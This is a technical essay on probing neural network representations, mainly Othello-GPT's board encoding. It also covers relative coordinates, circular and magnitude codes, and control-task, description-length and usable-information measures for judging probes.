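Black normally makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, but a pass reverses this. Suppose White makes move 50, Black has no legal reply, and White also makes move 51. It is now Black's turn, although after 51 moves it would normally be White's. Anyone who assigns the labels by move number will mislabel every disc on the board, calling the white ones "mine" and the black ones "theirs", until someone passes again.

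*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied Othello-GPT on games whose move lists don't record passes. When a player passes, the same colour moves twice in a row and the network gets no signal that this has happened. The network's vocabulary has a token for passing, but these games never use it. *MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of Othello-like games, instead counts a pass as a move, so the move number still determines whose turn it is.

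Researchers have labelled their boards in different ways. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" and "theirs" by odd and even moves, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same definition for what it calls an egocentric view of the board. Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Baldwin also converts each board separately, and notes that this is "more subtle than just switching every other state" because of forced passes, which occur mainly towards the end of the game.

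The choice between the two ways of labelling hardly affects average accuracy. With labels from replay, the linear probes of Cao and colleagues score 99.4% to 99.5% in the last three layers, and Nanda and colleagues report 99.4% to 99.6% in the same layers. Where the two ways of labelling disagree, they disagree about every disc, so at least one of the probes must fail in those positions unless the network holds both codes at once. The two error rates add up to about 1%, so if the test games are comparable, the disputed positions can't make up much more than 1% of all positions.

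That is too few for an average score to show what the network does after a pass. The probe for the player to move has the same weakness, since a probe that only registered whether the move number was odd or even might also score above 99%. The network's own predictions are better evidence. If Othello-GPT inferred whose turn it was from the move number, it would predict the wrong player's moves after a pass, and many of them would be illegal. Its top prediction is illegal only once in ten thousand cases, so it must handle most passes correctly unless they are extremely rare.

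It isn't obvious how the network does this. A player passes only when the position leaves them no legal move, so the network has to detect that before it can determine whose discs count as "mine". Attention heads that pick out every second move can't detect it by themselves.

A direct test would use only positions that follow a single pass and score the same activations against both sets of labels. If the code follows the real player to move, a probe trained on ordinary positions should match the replay labels and disagree with the move-number labels on almost every disc. If the code follows the move number, the result should be reversed, and some later step must correct for the pass. The test should leave out the moment of the pass itself, because "mine" could then refer to either the player who is stuck or the one who moves next. Cao and colleagues skip such positions when they analyse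 which moves are legal.

Labels based on move numbers can also make a network look worse than it is late in the game, when passes are most common. Nanda and colleagues report that their probes lose accuracy near the end of games, and inverted labels may explain part of that loss.

### Which labels are natural

Nanda and colleagues state that their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. Othello-GPT encodes black and white nonlinearly, and it encodes mine and theirs linearly. Whether a code is linear depends on which labels the probe is trained to predict. The two sets of labels are algebraically interchangeable, because $m^2 = 1$ means that $d = rm$ can also be written as $r = dm$. If the network had stored black, white and the player to move, linear probes would have read black and white easily and failed on mine and theirs.

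Labelling discs as mine or theirs suits the task better than labelling them black or white. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal squares unchanged, and the network only has to predict legal squares. Hazineh and colleagues similarly point out that the rules for a legal move require only knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. A network that stored black and white would have to combine each disc's colour with whose turn it is before it could look for lines to outflank.

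People usually look at the board from outside the game, where the discs are black and white no matter whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues refer to this habit when they warn about preconceptions, and they admit that "mine" and "theirs" look like the sensible labels only in hindsight. They also give the example of gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If researchers found a neuron that holds the squared distance in a network that computes this force, they could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The square is arguably the more natural quantity for computing the force. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder".

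Adding the "mine" direction to Othello-GPT's activations changes its predicted moves as we would expect if the network stores colours relative to the player whose turn it is. The relative reading therefore rests on more than the interpreter's preference.

The wrong labels also reduce a linear probe's score much less in the physics example than they did with the discs. Squared distance grows whenever distance grows, and for distances spread evenly between 0 and 1 their correlation is 0.97. A researcher who probed for plain distance would get a good score and might never find out that the network stored its square. A disc's ownership has almost no correlation with its colour, so with the wrong labels the linear probe missed nearly everything it could have learned about the discs.

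## Other changes of form: rotation, relative coordinates, other variables and other places

The labels were the wrong choice for Othello-GPT's colours. The probe, the layer or the assumption that a network records a position square by square can also be wrong. A network might store a complete board along directions that an existing probe does not read, record positions relative to a piece that moves, or store only what the last move changed. It might also store the board at a point in the sequence that nobody has probed.

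### A rotated board

Take the two discs again, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, and suppose a network stores these two numbers instead of $d_1$ and $d_2$:

$$x_1 = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is the original pair rotated by 45 degrees. Anyone who reads $x_1$ as the colour of disc 1 will get zero both for two black discs and for two white ones. A newly trained linear probe can still recover the colour, because $d_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is a weighted sum. A rotation therefore hides a board only from researchers who reuse an old probe or examine the stored numbers one at a time.

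*MetaOthello* provides a full-sized case with a game called Iago, which has the same rules as Othello but scrambled move tokens, so the token for C4 in one game might stand for G7 in the other. A single eight-layer network learned both games from 20 million move lists of each, and its predictions were close to ideal in both. Separate linear probes for each game then learned to label each square mine, theirs or empty. At each layer, the probes give 192 directions per game, three for each of the 64 squares, and each direction is a list of 512 weights.

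The usual way to compare two directions $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\| \|v\|)$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For directions with the same meaning in the two games, such as "C3 is mine", the average cosine similarity was about 0.03, no higher than for random probes. Someone who tried the Othello probes on Iago games would probably have concluded that the network stored no board for Iago.

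To check for a rotation, *MetaOthello* uses orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let the rows of $W_O$ be the 192 directions for Othello and the rows of $W_I$ the matching directions for Iago. The method looks for the matrix $R$ that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \; \| W_O R - W_I \|^2$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the angles between the directions in a set stay the same. The closed-form solution is $R = U V^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $W_O^\top W_I$. With one such matrix for each layer, the average similarity between the two games' directions rose from 0.03 to 0.98.

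That number means little without a baseline, because the method fits $R$ to the same directions it then scores. If each game had only one direction, some rotation would always bring the similarity to exactly 1. With 192 directions, $R$ still has a lot of freedom, since a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles and a set of probe directions has only 98,304 weights. A rotation can't match every pair of sets perfectly, because it preserves the angles within each set. But random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two random sets have similar angles and a rotation can match them fairly well. Random probes with the same distribution of weights reached 0.68 after alignment. The evidence for a shared board is the gap between 0.68 and 0.98, which means that the directions for Iago's squares lie at nearly the same angles to each other as the directions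 for Othello's.

*MetaOthello* avoids this problem in a further test by using different games for fitting and testing. The researchers fit a single rotation to pairs of activations from matching Othello and Iago games, pooled over all layers and moves. The network then processes a new Othello game, the researchers rotate its activations at one layer, and the remaining layers finish the computation. If the board representations for the two games differ only by a rotation, the network should now predict Iago's tokens for the legal squares. The score is 1 for ideal predictions, 0 for spreading the probability evenly over all tokens, and negative for putting high probability on wrong tokens. Without the rotation, the score was $-2.9$, as expected if the network was still predicting Othello tokens. After a rotation at any of the first seven layers, it was nearly perfect.

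At the eighth layer, however, a rotation worked for the first prediction of a game and then got steadily worse. *MetaOthello* attributes this to the lack of later layers, without which the rotation can only translate a finished prediction and can't change the computation that led to it. The network comes from a single training run, so it isn't known how much the results vary between runs.

Another result in *MetaOthello* is hard to interpret because it relies on reused probes. In a variant called DelFlank, outflanked discs leave the board instead of changing colour, and the rule for legal moves is looser. A network trained on both Othello and DelFlank can be given move lists that are legal in both games but lead to different boards. On such lists, probes for the Othello board were about 99% accurate at layer 5, while probes for the DelFlank board were only about 67% accurate. *MetaOthello*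 concludes that the network keeps the Othello board and lets the DelFlank board degrade. This is plausible, since by move 10 only about 19 games out of the 20 million DelFlank training games would still be legal under both sets of rules, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to keep the DelFlank board. But the DelFlank probes were trained on random DelFlank games, and they would also have failed if the network had stored the board along other directions in these rare cases. New probes trained on the shared lists could distinguish the two explanations.

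### Matching one network with another

Procrustes alignment can also compare separate networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, from the small GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters such as Mistral. They aligned the final-layer activations of pairs of models. The cosine similarity was between 69% and 93% when they specified which activations belonged to the same position, and between 73% and 97% when the algorithm inferred the matches. They read this as strong evidence that different models learn similar features of the board.

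The evidence seems weaker than that. The table of similarities has no random baseline. The 0.68 in *MetaOthello* shows how much similarity alignment alone can produce, although the right baseline for these models would be a different number. The aligned models had also seen only 20,000 games each, and their top predicted move in randomly generated games was illegal 27% to 38% of the time. The last layer's activations feed directly into the next-move prediction, so two models that predict similar moves would have similar activations there whether or not they represented the board similarly. Showing that the board representations match would require aligning the probe directions for the squares, as *MetaOthello* does.

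### "My king" and "the white king"

Two studies from 2024 examined whether networks trained on chess also store pieces by relative colour, as Othello-GPT does. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games. Linear probes with the labels "mine" and "yours" identified the contents of a square with up to 99.6% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained copy.

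The score can't show that this is a second case of relative colours, because Karvonen trained one set of probes on the positions before White's moves and another on the positions before Black's. With the turn fixed, as in the split probes on Othello-GPT, labelling the pieces by colour would have given the same score. The result shows that the board is readable once the researcher has supplied the turn.

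Better evidence comes from a method that uses no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained such autoencoders on a chess network and on Othello-GPT. It reports that the features the researchers could interpret typically described the board relative to the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Since the autoencoders were trained without labels, this relative view must come from the networks. But the paper does not report how many features followed this pattern, and the rest of the study avoided the issue by using only activations from just before White's moves.

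A direct test would be to repeat Nanda's colour-swapping check from Othello-GPT on a chess network. Because White's and Black's pawns move in opposite directions, swapping the pieces' colours preserves the legal moves only if one also mirrors the board, so that C2 becomes C7. A network might mirror its squares in the same way, and a probe that swapped only the colours would then look for Black's pawns at the wrong end of the board.

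Programmers make similar choices. Fast Othello programs commonly store a position as two 64-bit numbers, one marking the discs of the player to move and the other the opponent's discs, and swap the two after every move. The numbers don't record which player is Black, so someone searching the program's memory for a table of black and white discs would not find one.

### Coordinates measured from a moving point

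Programs can also store locations in relative form. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) describes a hand-written grid whose origin is always the agent's square, so a goal two squares to the agent's right looks the same wherever the agent is on the map. To show the whole map from any position, the grid has to be nearly twice as wide and twice as high as the map. An 11×11 map needs 21×21 cells, because offsets run from $-10$ to $10$. The chess engine Stockfish uses a related encoding, in which the inputs to its evaluation network combine the square of each piece with the square of a king. A king move can therefore change the inputs for pieces that have not moved.

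If a network uses coordinates of this kind, whether a linear probe can read the map depends on how the researcher puts the question. Consider a single row of squares, with the agent on square $a$ and the goal at offset $r$, so that the goal is on square $g = a + r$. Suppose the network stores $a$ and $r$. A probe with one class for each square, which answers the question "where is the goal?", can give square $k$ the score

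$$2k(a + r) - k^2 = g^2 - (g - k)^2$$

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of $a$ and $r$ plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. The right-hand side is highest when $k = g$, so this probe is always right.

Most board probes work differently. They take one square at a time and ask what is on it. A linear probe for "is the goal on square 5?" adds some score $f(a)$ for the agent's position to some score $h(r)$ for the offset, and answers yes if the total is positive. The goal is on square 5 when the agent is on 3 with offset 2, or on 2 with offset 3, which requires

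$$f(3) + h(2) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(2) + h(3) > 0$$

The goal is on square 4 or 6 when the agent is on 2 with offset 2, or on 3 with offset 3, which requires

$$f(2) + h(2) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(3) + h(3) < 0$$

Both pairs add up to the same four terms, so no linear probe can meet all four conditions. This is the same contradiction as with the disc colours, with the agent's position replacing the player to move. If the network stored the offset but not the agent's own position, the goal's square would be missing.

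*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) may report an example of this. It uses probes to decode the contents of each grid cell from the activations of a language model that moves through the grid. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe only 39.1%, which suggests, according to the paper, that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly. Li and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a similar gap in Othello-GPT. Labelling each cell by its offset from the agent would be an easy way to test whether the two gaps also have the same explanation.

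Some evidence suggests that trained networks use both viewpoint-dependent coordinates and coordinates fixed to the environment. *Probing neural representations of scene perception in a hippocampally dependent task* (2023) examines a network whose layers are named after brain regions in and around the hippocampus. Information about where objects appear on the screen drops sharply after the layer called MEC. A linear readout can effectively recover their positions in the environment only from a layer called CA3. A probe trained on the wrong kind of position for a layer would have missed most of what the network held about location.

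Relative coordinates are not always the better guess, though. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) tried to decode the goal's direction relative to the agent from a network that had learned to navigate using street images. Even with a nonlinear decoder, the average error was about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Othello-GPT seems to combine relative colours with absolute squares. According to a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the network checks whether moves are legal with separate neurons for particular squares, rather than with one pattern that it applies everywhere on the board.

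### A list of connections in place of a grid

A maze can be drawn as a grid with walls or written as a list of the neighbouring cells that are connected. A 6×6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbours. If the maze has no loops and every cell can be reached, 35 pairs are connected and the other 25 have a wall between them. The list therefore determines the grid by a fixed rule, which puts a wall between every pair of neighbours not on the list.

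Researchers have trained transformers on mazes given as a list of connections in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start, the target and the path between them. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, looked for the walls in the vector at the single token that marks the beginning of the path. In their best network, linear probes could reconstruct the maze from that vector at the second layer, with occasional missing or extra walls. The network had evidently gathered the whole list into that vector, in a form close to a grid.

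Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found that newer networks store the maze in a more scattered form. At each semicolon, some attention heads in the first layer attend one or three tokens back, to the two cells listed before it, and copy them into the semicolon's vector. A probe on any one of these vectors would therefore find only one connection, and a decoder has to combine all of them to recover the grid. The input is already a list of connections, so this form takes little computation and is weaker evidence of an internal map than the single vector in the earlier study.

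The networks also differed in how they encoded connections. Spies and colleagues compared two networks that differed mainly in how they encoded the positions of tokens. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that one network had a single feature for each connection, while the other had two, a general one for semicolons and one for the particular connection. They suggest that this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks failed. A linear probe gives a single direction for a connection, and moving the activations along it would also disturb the general semicolon feature. The probe could still read the connection correctly, because reading doesn't require separating the two features.

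### What changed on the last move

Othello-GPT's activations contain more than the current board. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the last move had flipped. Because most squares do not flip on any given move, they measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs that a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The probes scored 97.1 out of 100.

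A record of flips does not amount to a board, but it does if the network also keeps the board from one move earlier. For a single square, let $p$ be the earlier label, with $+1$ for a disc of the player who was then about to move, $-1$ for a disc of the other player and $0$ for an empty square. Let $f$ be 1 if the last move flipped the disc and $n$ be 1 if the last move placed it, and let both be 0 otherwise. As long as nobody passes, the present label $r$, from the view of the new player to move, is

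$$r = -p - 2f - n$$

$p$ has a minus sign because the players change roles. In the opening C4, C3 from earlier, D4 was black before White's move to C3, so it was "theirs" for White and $p = -1$. The move flips the disc on D4, so $f = 1$. The formula gives $r = 1 - 2 = -1$, or "theirs" for Black, which is correct because D4 is now white. For C3, $p = 0$ and $n = 1$, which also gives $-1$.

Since the formula is a weighted sum, a linear probe can read the present board from these three records even if the network doesn't store that board separately. It can do nearly as well without the flips. If a move flips two discs on average, which is a guess, a probe given only the earlier board and the last move will get two of the 64 squares wrong and score about 97%. The same applies in reverse. In a network trained on 6×6 Othello, linear probes could read the board before the last move almost as well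 as the present one, but they could have got most of that score from the present board and the last move alone. A high average score therefore doesn't show which of the two boards a network keeps. To find out, one has to score the probes only on the flipped discs, where the boards differ.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the record of flips. They picked a disc that had just flipped, subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where the disc had kept its old colour. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player to move, so the "flipped" direction may partly overlap with the "theirs" direction, which may explain some of the edit's effect.

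Some derived variables don't contain enough information to reconstruct the board. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found a feature in the chess network that activates when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. A network that kept only features like this one would lack the pieces' locations, even though the features describe the position correctly.

### The right place to look

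In Othello every token is a complete move, so there is a definite board after each one. The chess networks read games one character at a time. The text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" has 13 characters but only three moves. After the "N", it is clear that a knight will move but not where, so no single board corresponds to that point. A move can be incomplete even after the square is named, because when a pawn reaches the last row, as in "e8=Q", the new piece appears only in the final character.

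A researcher who probed at every character would have to choose labels for these incomplete moves. If the labels always gave the board after the last completed move, a network that already represented the knight as gone from its old square after reading "N" would seem to have made a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by reading activations only at the character just before White's move, where the previous move is complete and the board is definite. Their scores therefore don't cover the characters in between or Black's turns.

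The maze networks have a similar problem with token position, because the vector at a semicolon and the vector at the start of the path hold different amounts of information about the same maze. Some chess networks process the board as 64 vectors, one per square, so a probe's result can depend on which square's vector it reads.

The choice of layer to probe also matters. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, probes read the board most accurately at layer 6. In his 16-layer network, they did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. If he had probed only layer 6 of each, the larger network would have seemed to track the board less well, even though it made slightly fewer illegal moves and won more games.

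## Nonlinear codes and the decoder that does the work

Changing the labels, the direction or the layer can make a failed linear probe work. For some codes none of these changes helps in practice, and reading them requires a decoder that does some computation itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer came from the decoder rather than the network.

### A value on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B store the days of the week as points in calendar order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, an ideal version of the code puts day $\alpha$ at the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. The last column of the table gives the best estimate of the day's number from a single weighted sum of the two coordinates.

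| Day | Number | Point on the circle | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) | 4.0 |

The weighted sum accounts for 66% of the variance in the day numbers, but it puts Monday between Wednesday and Thursday. No projection of the circle onto a straight line can keep the days in order and also keep Sunday next to Monday.

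The "circular probe" of Engels and colleagues avoids the problem by predicting the two coordinates instead of the day's number. The probe is a linear map, so a circle is another case where new labels are enough. An ordinary linear classifier with seven classes works too, because the score $x_1\cos(2\pi k/7) + x_2\sin(2\pi k/7)$ is highest for the right day $k$. Engels and colleagues call the code nonlinear only in the sense that it needs a plane instead of a line. A linear probe still cannot read some properties from a circle. For example, if a network placed the eight columns of a board around a circle, no linear probe could separate the odd columns from the even ones, because each group surrounds the centre.

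To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's, set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, one more than expected from guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the sums.

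The circle may also represent only the seven days, not the times between them. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shifted the point towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the point along the circle had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted, and in an early layer the model's response stayed nearly constant around each day and then jumped between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states which happen to lie on a circle. This wouldn't matter for a board, since its squares are discrete anyway, but when a researcher fits a smooth curve through a few points, the points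 in between may not mean anything.

### A value stored by magnitude

A magnitude code is harder to read. Take three discs, with black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, and suppose a network stores them in a single number:

$$h = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 + 0.16\,d_3$$

Black, white, white gives $h = 1 - 0.4 - 0.16 = 0.44$. The discs can be read back in order. Since $h$ is positive, the first disc is black. Subtracting its contribution of 1 leaves $-0.56$, so the second disc is white. Adding back 0.4 leaves $-0.16$, so the third is white too. This always works, because each disc outweighs all the later ones together.

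A linear probe on $h$ can only set a threshold. It classifies the first disc correctly every time, but the second in at most six of the eight possible rows and the third in at most five. Different labels can in principle fix this too. If each complete row of discs is its own class, a linear classifier can pick the nearest of the eight values, and the same method works for any finite set of distinct points. It is impractical for longer sequences, since nine items with 30 possible values each would need about 20 trillion classes.

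In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a nonlinear code in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a single vector at each step. These networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Gates controlled how much of each new symbol entered the vector. In the smallest networks, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each symbol was stored at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because a decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

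A linear probe trained to recover the sequence from the networks' final 64-number vector succeeded 1% of the time, and an ordinary nonlinear probe succeeded 4% of the time. An onion probe, which identifies the dominant symbol, subtracts it at the right scale and repeats, succeeded 97% of the time. Someone who had tried only the first two would probably have concluded that the vector no longer contained the sequence, although the networks repeated 97% of sequences without a mistake.

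To test whether the networks use the code, Csordás and colleagues edited it. To replace one symbol with another at position $j$, they added the difference between the two symbols' learned vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on $j$. In the three-disc example, turning the second disc from white to black means adding $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. That gives $h = 1.24$, which decodes as black, black, white. The edited networks produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, but only 21% when the researchers fixed two of the learned scaling terms at 1. Edits based on the assumption that each symbol, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, has its own linear part of the vector worked at most 1% of the time.

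The evidence that the code is nonlinear is that linear edits and probes failed in the small networks. The successful edit alone would not prove it, because that edit also worked at least 91% of the time in larger networks, where linear probes could read the sequence. It is doubtful that a network that tracks a board uses a similar code. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that an onion code suits items that a network needs in a fixed order. A network needs all the squares at once to find legal moves.

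### When the probe does the computing

The onion probe succeeds because its designers built the peeling procedure into it. A strong probe could similarly succeed on Othello by replaying the game from the moves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe the general problem that if the activations preserve all of the input, as a transformer's do, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

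Their remedy is to give the probe a second task whose answers the network can't have learned. They probed ELMo, a language model that assigns a vector to each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, so that a probe could only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

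Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may arise because word identities are easier to read there, and a probe can use them to guess the part of speech.

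In a board game, the label depends on the whole history of moves, so random labels need a different design. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a state through a sequence, and its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. On a task with permutations of three objects, the control probes scored between 17.5% and 17.9%, about what a probe could score from position in the sequence alone. The probe trained on the correct labels scored 93.8% on the transformer.

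This rules out memorisation, but it does little to detect a probe that computes the board from the moves. A probe that had learned to replay Othello would get every real board right and do no better than the baseline on the control, because the shuffled labels follow no rule. Its selectivity would be as high as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property, but that doesn't follow for a board, because the activations might hold only the list of moves. Probing an untrained copy of the network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, is a better check for replaying, though not a conclusive one. Training might make the list of moves easier to read without turning it into a board, and a replaying probe would then be more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one.

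Control tasks have also drawn objections in their original setting. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the vectors come from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's contribution.

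Description-length probing instead charges the probe for what it has to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, so that she pays only for labels the probe did not expect. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, activations $x$, labels $y$ and $S$ blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

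$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples gives a short code, while one that needs most of the data gives a long code even if it ends up just as accurate.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The codes for the real and random tags took 96 and 515 kilobits, or about 0.1 and 0.5 bits per word. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate with the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. In Othello, this method should flag some probes that pass control tasks, because a probe that must work out how discs flip will presumably need many more games than one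 that only reads off the colours.

The method's weakness is that the code length leaves out what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, which includes the form of the probe, its initial random values and the learning algorithm. If the probe had the rules of Othello built in, it would have nothing to learn, and the bare list of moves would give a very short code for the board. With a standard probe, the onion code would seem to require many bits, although the network reads it easily. Voita and Titov found that their results barely changed across ten probe settings, but all ten were ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers. The method also provides no threshold for how many bits are too many.

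Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting a probe's complexity. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They therefore call it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has merely learned the task.

The argument is correct if the goal is to measure mutual information. But we already know that for Othello-GPT this equals the full entropy of the board, so better probes would only bring the estimate closer to a known value. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers measure how easy the information is to extract, though they don't propose a measure.

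### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* supplies one. It starts from a decoder class $V$. The conditional $V$-entropy is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that decoders in the class can approach:

$$H_V(B \mid A) = \inf_{f \in V} E\left[-\log_2 f[A](B)\right]$$

$H_V(B)$ is the same quantity for decoders that receive no activations. The usable information is the difference:

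$$I_V(A \to B) = H_V(B) - H_V(B \mid A)$$

Both terms use the same class, so the measure includes only what the activations add for a decoder in that class. The class must include decoders that ignore the activations, so that the result is never negative. If $V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

With a restricted class of decoders, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting an intercepted message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because computation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. A network that works out the colours of the discs from a list of moves can therefore gain usable information at every layer.

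Take the disc colour $d = rm$ again, and suppose that ownership $r$ and the player to move $m$ are independent and each is $+1$ half the time. Without the activations, the colour has an entropy of 1 bit. The best linear decoder gives both colours even odds, because of the exclusive-or pattern, and its surprise is also 1 bit. Hence

$$I_{\text{linear}}(A \to d) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Now allow decoders with two hidden units, which are enough to compute $rm$. The decoder

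$$p(\text{black}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,rm}}$$

gives the right colour a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-k})$ in all four cases. Its surprise is $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$, which is about 0.01 bits for $k = 5$ and gets as close to zero as we like for larger $k$. So

$$I_{\text{two units}}(A \to d) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

Both calculations use the same activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

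A linear decoder can beat a coin toss in accuracy even when the usable information is zero. For example, a decoder that uses the score $r + m - 1$ picks the right colour in three of the four cases, so its accuracy is 75%. But in the fourth case it gives the wrong colour a high probability, which raises its average surprise to 1.44 bits, worse than giving even odds.

By this measure, state is missing relative to $V$ if $H_V(B \mid A)$ is above zero. The colour is missing for linear decoders but fully available to decoders with two hidden units. This sense of "missing" is weaker than the one based on merged histories, where no decoder can recover the state.

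### What justifies a decoder class

If the verdict depends on $V$, researchers can get the verdict they want by choosing a weak class to find that a network lacks something, or a strong one to find that it has a board. They need an independent reason for their choice.

One practical reason to limit the class of probes is the amount of data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves a bound on estimation error that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with the number of examples. A class that is too rich for the data can overfit and give an unreliable estimate. This is a good argument against enormous probes, but it concerns the researcher's data set, not the network.

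A better reason for choosing one kind of decoder over another is how the network uses the activations next. Pimentel and colleagues credit Saphra and Lopez with the idea that simple probes are useful because they may show whether information is structured so that later processing can easily use it. In Othello-GPT, the last layer's vector passes through only a matrix and a softmax to produce the predicted move. Linear decoders are therefore the natural class there, and the output can't use a colour that exists only as a product. After an earlier layer, the next layer includes an MLP with a hidden layer, much like a nonlinear probe, which can compute the product. The same code could therefore count as readable after the fourth layer and unreadable after the eighth.

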